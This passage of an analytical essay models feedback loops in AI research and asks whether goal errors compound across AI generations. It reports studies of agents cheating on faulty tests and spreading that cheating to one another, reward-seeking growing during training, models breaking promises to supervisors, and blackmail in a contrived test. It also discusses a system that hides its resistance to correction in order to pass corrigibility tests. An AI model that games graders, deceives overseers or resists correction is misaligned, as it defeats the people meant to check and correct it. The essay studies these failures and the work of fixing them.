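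The length of the delay depends on how soon AI can do the remaining tasks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, reports that economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier than that scenario assumes.

History supports Jones on the main point. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. This precedent is weaker evidence about AI research, because computers did the same tasks more cheaply while people still chose the hypotheses, and AI may take over that choice as well. Some bottlenecks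 would remain even then, because experiments need computing power and cleverer researchers can't always make do with less of it.

AI research may also have fewer weak links than the economy around it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but not at most other work. Economic growth would then be a poor indicator of AI progress inside the laboratories. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link is enough to break a chain. An AI system that excels only at software could still do great harm by hacking the financial system.

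### Ceilings

Ceilings limit how far AI can improve, and they remain even as AI gets better at research. Some are low, though others may be far off. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, research can at most double its speed. Ord lists limits set by silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and the physical resources of the solar system. He adds that an explosion might stall well before any of these limits because of flaws in the AI it started from.

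Burtsev simulated the loop under a fixed ceiling. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level competence, halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way there. The peaks below follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
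| Slightly above the threshold | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the strengths of the loop for illustration, so the table is useful only for comparing the scenarios. Nothing dramatic happens at a reproduction number of 1, because progress gets harder near the ceiling, which soon brings the number back down. The squared term in Zaliapin and Ghil's climate equation has a similar effect. But the ceiling does little to prevent rapid progress. In the last row, AI still goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months.

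Physical construction could slow the transition from AGI to superintelligence. In a separate calculation, Burtsev assumed that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply of effective computing power grows by about 28% a year. On those assumptions, even if the world had eight times the computing power AGI needs when AGI arrived, the half-year transition in the table would take ten years. This too is a delay, and it would shrink if better software reduced the computing power required.

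The meaning of a ceiling also depends on what A measures. Ord notes that many recent models describe an explosion in efficiency, and so in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes that a software explosion requires both efficiency and intelligence to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Some measures can reach infinity harmlessly. If A is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake, an infinite A just means that the system is 100% reliable on that kind of task.

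Bottlenecks and ceilings also limit what we can learn by measuring the loop. If the research equation held with constant exponents, an F above 1 this year would mean an F above 1 in every later year. Without that assumption, Ord argues, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may be weak at one stage and strong later, or the reverse. He still counts a measured value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models, because a loop that keeps getting shorter would be a warning that growth rates alone do not provide.

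## How strong is the AI research loop, and can the estimate be narrowed?

The AI research loop has probably been below its threshold, on average, since coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) appeared in early 2025. In surveys, technical staff report that AI makes them between 1.4 and 4 times as productive. That implies a loop strength F of roughly 0.14 to 0.56, and long-run growth 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. The data are poor, and F is probably rising, so an estimate can go out of date before anyone narrows it.

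### Returns to research

Most published estimates concern the returns to research, r, which is roughly what F would be if AI did all the research.

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the number of times efficiency has doubled in a field by the number of times research effort has doubled. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and put r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

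Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out improvements made after a model's main training and entirely new abilities, each of which might double r, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and some of them may have depended on that growth.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning include 1, and the range for language models starts just above it.

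Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. If the number of those researchers grew more slowly, total effort also grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Growth in computing power biases the estimate upward, because the method attributes to researchers gains that came partly from bigger machines.

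Chan and colleagues calculated from the central values that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months if AI took over all the research and nothing else held it back. But the averages they used put λ, the exponent on research effort, at 1.40, and the standard research equation caps it at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months. This difference matters less than the assumption that r stays at 1.4 throughout.

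### Can researchers replace computing power?

Counting people leaves out the other main input to AI research, computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far computing power and researchers can replace each other in AI research. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If it is above 1, each input can replace the other fairly easily, but if it is below 1, progress needs both and is limited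 by the scarcer one.

Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. In the second, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the leading models. Chips had become cheaper, but these experiments had become more expensive because the models had grown so much. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their economic model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

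An r above 1 is enough for an explosion if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers soon stops helping. At an elasticity of exactly 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. That share would reduce Ho and Whitfill's central values for r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

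The data aren't good enough to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year, and no company had published how it divided its computing power. They assumed that every year each company used a third as much for research as for training its models. A later estimate is that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much as its final training runs. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the result if the ratio stays constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and the second calculation depends on how that number changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

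### Cheaper AI labour and new abilities

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency progress, which makes AI cheaper to run on tasks it can already do, and capability progress, which extends it to new tasks. Both returns have to exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion.

He combined four estimates of efficiency growth and found that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

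Tadepalli measured capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to bigger training runs, Tadepalli estimated the returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

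Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the spread of the inputs to cover the published disagreements. The simulations are more useful for showing which disagreement matters most. Knowing the speed of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

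In three of his four sources, efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2 a year. The fourth source's figure is only 1.1, which excludes improvements that help mainly in large training runs. By that source's estimate, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023 with those improvements included, but only 2.6-fold without them. A loop limited to a fixed stock of chips might gain much less from such improvements than the industry has so far.

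### From reported speed-ups to a loop strength

To find out how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three terms that companies could in principle measure:

F = (returns to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency).

They set the first term at 1, because efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the third term is 4.5 divided by ln 2, or about 6.5.

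F therefore reaches 1 when one more index point adds about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers gave lower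 figures, between 1.4 and 2.

Cunningham and colleagues did not convert these speed-ups into values of F, but F can be calculated from their terms as 6.5 × ln(speed-up) / 16. A fourfold speed-up gives an F of 0.56.

| Speed-up over 16 index points | Loop strength F | Long-run growth, compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
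| About 12 times | 1 | no steady rate |

The most doubtful assumption is that a reported speed-up measures total research effort. People may misjudge how much AI helps them, and even an accurate estimate covers only their own tasks. Research also needs chips to run experiments. If labour makes up a third of research spending and nothing else changes, a fourfold increase in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). F is then 0.19, and the loop raises growth by less than a quarter.

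The data are also mismatched, because the engineers who reported the fourfold speed-up were using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8. F would be 0.45 if the true difference was 20 points and 0.75 if it was 12.

F could be above the threshold if efficiency improves faster. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that it improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, r is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, and a fourfold speed-up gives an F of 1.18. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself therefore depends on the threefold estimate.

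The calculation also averages over the whole period. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. F would still average 0.56, but it would have been 0.38 over the first 12 points and 1.13 over the last four. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more than it used to, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

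### What the companies report

Company statistics are clear evidence that AI is doing more of the work, but much weaker evidence that progress is faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, gives the running time of coding agents in the company's research organisation. Until June, the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent got as much done in a workday as a person, the total labour would be 4.1 times what people supply alone, about the same as the speed-up in Anthropic's survey.

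A day of an agent's work is probably worth less than that. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company's computing power had grown too. OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures.

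In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. One would expect such uneven results if a few weak links hold back the whole process.

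Two of Anthropic's measures for 2026 give very different values of F. Chan and colleagues cite the company's report that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% now took no time and AI did nothing to speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast, which gives an F of 0.12 in the formula above. Anthropic also reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A speed-up of 8 gives an F of 0.84. Neither is a good estimate, because the first ignores partial help and the second treats code output as research output.

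Tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems, but they have to keep up with the models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### The margin to the threshold

The margin allows a rough comparison with climate because a given margin corresponds to the same chance of crossing the threshold in both cases. F is a product of uncertain terms, so its error is closer to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the table below measures the margin in standard deviations of the logarithm of F. The table combines the speed-ups above with Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency returns, r = 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), instead of assuming that r is exactly 1.

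| Speed-up over 16 index points | F, with 95% range | Margin | Chance that F is 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.15 (0.06–0.34) | 4.4 | under 0.01% |
| 2 times | 0.30 (0.13–0.71) | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 4 times | 0.60 (0.25–1.42) | 1.2 | 12% |

If AI has doubled research effort, the margin is 2.7, the same as in Roe and Baker's 2007 example. The margin is less than half as large if AI has quadrupled research effort. If we treat the speed-up as uncertain, with a 90% probability that it is between 1.4 and 4, the margin is about 2, compared with 4.8 in the 2020 climate assessment.

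The comparison makes the AI estimate look more certain than it is. The error in the table covers only the inputs, but the research equation itself may be wrong in ways that have no close counterpart in the physics of the Earth's energy balance. The table also describes an average over the recent past, when AI did less of the research than it does now.

### Data and experiments

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than before, and if so, an r calculated from older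 data no longer applies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form.

Better data on r would help a great deal if F stayed constant. With a fourfold speed-up, halving the error in r would raise the margin from 1.2 to 2.3 and lower the chance of being above the threshold from 12% to 1%. But if F rose from 0.60 to 0.78 in the meantime, the margin would fall back to 1.2.

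Companies could address the disagreement over computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen numbers of people and amounts of computing power, then comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

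A randomised trial could also measure the middle term, by giving some teams a newer model and others an older one. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9% improvement from a 15% one. A five-point gap should make the difference much easier to detect, because research would be about 2.2 times as productive at the threshold, compared with 1.5 times at the rate Cunningham and colleagues calculated. The trial would have to measure finished research, since faster coding alone may not produce more of it, and the company would have to repeat the trial as models improved.

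### The capability trend as whole-system evidence

Climate scientists narrowed their range by adding evidence from how the whole planet had responded to a known forcing. The equivalent evidence for AI would be the overall trend in capability. If outside inputs keep growing at the same rate and the loop makes progress m times as fast, then F is 1 − 1/m.

METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. That is 1.5 times as fast, which would imply an F of 0.33. Chan and colleagues describe a larger change, from doubling about every seven months to about every three months since 2024, which would imply 0.57. The fourfold speed-up gives almost exactly the same value, but probably by coincidence. The faster trend began before coding agents were available, when AI was doing little to speed up research, so the loop can't explain all of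 the acceleration.

To separate the loop from other causes, researchers would need to know how fast outside inputs were growing. In climate, the uncertain cooling effect of aerosols causes the same difficulty. Growth can also take years to reach the rate that a given F implies, so a recent rise in F would hardly show in the trend yet.

A changing F is harder to handle. Climate scientists faced a milder version of this problem, the pattern effect, and could use atmospheric models to correct for it. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how F changes as AI takes over more research tasks. The trend can therefore show that F was not very high over the last few years, but it is little help in predicting F next year.

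The two kinds of evidence would also share some errors. Researchers usually calculate efficiency progress as the part of capability growth that extra computing power does not explain. If the tests exaggerate capability growth, estimates of both r and the overall trend will be too high, and agreement between them will be weaker evidence than it seems.

The best evidence about the whole system might come from a slowdown. If computing power and staff stopped growing across the industry and AI kept improving at least as fast as before, that would be strong evidence that F is 1 or more. A restriction at one company is too easy to work around to be a good test. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security for its new Astra models, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

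## Do errors in an AI system's goals amplify in the same way?

They might, but nobody has measured whether they do. Researchers have found that a narrow fault in training can have wide effects, and that traits and unwanted behaviors can pass from one AI system to another. Only some of this evidence shows a feedback loop, and there are reasons to think AI systems could help reduce their own errors.

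The gain formula 1/(1 − f) applies only when an error feeds back and adds to itself. A small error can have a large effect without doing this. If a pharmacist misplaces a decimal point, the patient gets ten times the right dose, but the overdose does not make the next prescription worse. In AI, a goal error is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. It would feed back if, for example, a system with a flawed goal helped build its successor and passed the flaw on.

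### A toy model of inherited error

Suppose each generation of AI inherits a share a of its predecessor's goal error, and its own training adds a fresh error s (unrelated to the s in the research equation). Then

next error = a × (previous error) + s.

If a is below 1, the error settles at s/(1 − a). This is the climate formula with a in place of f and s in place of the first 1.2°C. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that goal errors follow such a rule or that a single number can describe them. The table sets s at 1 and starts with an error of 1.

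| Generation | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 57 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1,164 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | no limit |

If a is 0.5, misestimating it by 0.05 hardly matters, because the final error is still between 1.8 and 2.2. If a is 0.9, the same mistake puts the final error anywhere between 6.7 and 20. It is hard to tell from the early generations whether the error will level off. By the third generation, the error is 2.7 if a is 0.9 and 3.3 if a is 1.1, but the first will level off at 10 and the second will keep growing forever. If a is exactly 1, which means faithful copying, the error grows by s every generation without limit.

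### Broad effects from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small set of examples) for a narrow task could make it misbehave much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. In a June 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes models that learned to write insecure code, or to cheat in realistic scenarios, and then behaved badly in settings unrelated to that training.

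Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's alignment after narrow fine-tuning varies from one test question to another. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the model's existing tendencies as well as the fine-tuning examples.

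Good behaviour can spread widely too. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) into a model's normal reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*.

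Emergent misalignment is not a feedback loop, because the developers choose the training examples in advance and the model's later behaviour does not change them. In the toy model, it makes s larger, because a small flaw in the data produces a large fresh error. Doubling s doubles the final error, but it does not produce a long upper tail unless a is also close to 1. A loop would need a further step, such as using the misaligned model to write training data for the next one.

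### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers train models (students) on text that other models (teachers) wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even if the text is unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, and even makes cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

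The effect has limits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe it as a transfer between models with the same initialisation, meaning their training started from the same parameter values. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If so, the effect may matter less when developers retrain a whole model.

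Copying can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. As training went on, a student's preference could shift from its teacher's colour to one of the related ones.

Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind found inheritance in a more realistic setting. They examined three unwanted traits that Gemini, unlike other models, had after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers): negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that wrote the example answers. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. Filtering out the bad examples may therefore leave the trait in place.

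Students inherit these traits, but this shows only that a is above zero. For a to exceed 1, each generation of students would have to end up with more of the trait than its teachers had.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A clearer feedback loop appears when AI agents see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted agents as cheating if they made the faulty test pass.

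Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check had labelled each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer took over the labelling, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

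To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that same later round was only 12%.

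This is a loop in the strict sense, because agents see the cheats from the previous round, but its strength is hard to work out. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it could have directly influenced about 3% of them. Most of the initial 11% must have had another cause, perhaps seeing honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

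The rise from 11% to 30% therefore fits values of a both above and well below the threshold. If all the growth after the first round was contagion, a was about 1.4 per round. If each round also brought another 11 percentage points of new cheating, an a of about 0.75 is enough to produce the rise.

The loop also depends heavily on the task. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents (counting each agent once per round) followed the rule.

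Accepted cheats had less effect on agents that could not see the original conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the cheating spread through the text that agents could read. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a model's training data.

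### Does training strengthen reward-seeking?

Reinforcement learning can contain a loop of its own. A grader, usually another program, scores a model's answers, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this also spreads traits that merely tend to accompany high scores. For a trait that one can read off the answers themselves, the change in one step is

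change in the average trait = covariance of w and the trait,

where w is the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait gain probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and each step makes a flattering answer 1.5 times as likely relative to the others. The share rises to 14%, 20%, 27% and 36% over four steps. At first it grows almost in proportion to its current size, as in a loop above its threshold. Later the growth slows, because the share cannot exceed 100%. If flattering answers score worse than others, their share shrinks toward zero under the same equation.

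Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

Reward-seeking is a more dangerous trait that could grow in this way. A reward-seeking model tends to do what the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want, which is hard to detect because the two usually coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by giving two copies of a model different beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the developer's leadership wanted the opposite, and the other on documents with those preferences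 swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose wishes the model follows.

Researchers tested the model at four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then has to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
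|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The average over 14 coding evaluations also moved towards the grader's side during training, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but weaker evidence of a feedback loop, since a steady push from outside would also have increased reward-seeking.

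Højmark and colleagues describe how the error might escape correction. A reward-seeking model that predicts its grader well scores as highly as a model with the intended goals, so training does not penalise the difference. Safety tests may fail to tell the two apart for the same reason. Correction would then become less effective as the error grew, which would raise *a*.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This was one person's course project, so it does little to undermine the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume the growth is inevitable.

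Variety in the training tasks may partly explain this. Guessing what the grader wants can get reward in every environment, while a trick that works in one gets none in the next. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They say in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) that qualitative arguments have dominated the subject so far.

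### Can AI systems help to correct themselves?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that errors could shrink from one generation to the next. In *Corrigibility*, he calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made and stay in control.

He thinks most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. In a passage that *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes, he expects a distortion in such an agent's preferences to persist, or to drift further if later agents also pass on their values imperfectly. In the toy model, *a* would be about 1, and new errors would accumulate.

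A corrigible agent would prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may have those preferences slightly wrong, but it knows the overseer would want its understanding of them to improve. Each generation then removes part of the error, so a is below 1. Developers would only need to specify human values closely enough for the correction to start. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, which is much safer than walking on a balance beam.

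Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that this kind of correction works only on problems somebody can detect. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. Testing soon reveals leaks and drag, which the builder fixes. But the builder can't know whether the ship would survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear without a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers have no such theory for a system that has spent years doing research and redesigning itself.

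In effect, he objects that the value of a can differ between errors. As a made-up example, suppose a system gains no new errors but starts with a visible error of 10, which halves every generation, and a hidden error of 0.1, which grows by 50% every generation. The total falls from 10.1 to 1.1 over five generations, and anyone watching would conclude that correction is working. After 12 generations, though, the total has risen to 13.

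Gillen doubts that the AI's own help would do much to change this. An AI system predicting its own behaviour in unfamiliar conditions would also be guessing. Training a model on examples of its bad behaviour may remove the cause or only teach the model to pass the test, and developers cannot easily tell which. A capable system that discovered it preferred not to be corrected might still pass tests of corrigibility.

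He agrees that each fix improves the odds a little, but he expects the benefit to run out quickly and considers this route almost certain to fail. That estimate has much weaker support than the objection. He reached it by listing hidden faults he could imagine, and he acknowledges that this method can exaggerate the risk.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well correction works on known problems. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and kept improving them for up to 48 hours.

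For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Another part of the study more closely resembles one generation of AI correcting the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, but could not change the training method. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

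AI can therefore reduce errors quickly if a good test for them exists. But the experiment does not show that a is below 1 for goal errors in general. Chen and colleagues studied only failures that people had already defined, and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning. In the main experiment, their rules also prevented the agents from training a model on the agents' own output, which ruled out subliminal learning from the agents.

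A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. They warn that an AI researcher with a stronger drive for reward could manipulate the evaluations. An error in the researcher would then reach the model it was supposed to correct, completing the feedback loop.

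They also expect alignment research to slow once the remaining failures appear only in tasks that last for days. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so the AI research loop could speed up capability research more than alignment research.

### Two outcomes instead of one tail

Climate feedbacks combined amplify warming, but how strongly is uncertain. For errors in an AI system's goals, it is disputed whether feedback amplifies or reduces them. If plain copying gives an a of 1, a system that helps to correct itself lowers a, and one that protects its goals raises it.

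Suppose that a system is equally likely to be self-correcting, with an a between 0.4 and 0.6, or self-protecting, with an a between 1.05 and 1.15. As before, s is 1. By the 20th generation, the error is between 1.7 and 2.5 if the system is self-correcting and between 33 and 102 if it is self-protecting. The average over both cases is a little over 30, which is outside both ranges.

Here the probability forms two separate clusters, whereas Roe and Baker's long tail comes from a single bell curve. Evidence about which cluster is correct could greatly change the chance of a bad outcome, but estimating *a* more precisely within each cluster would hardly affect it.

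Both clusters could also apply to the same kind of system. Christiano's argument requires developers to get "close enough", which implies a boundary. A system with a small initial error would accept correction and improve, but one with a larger error might resist correction and get worse. If developers were near that boundary, a small mistake could lead to a very different result even though the feedback follows the same rule.

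### Why nobody has measured a

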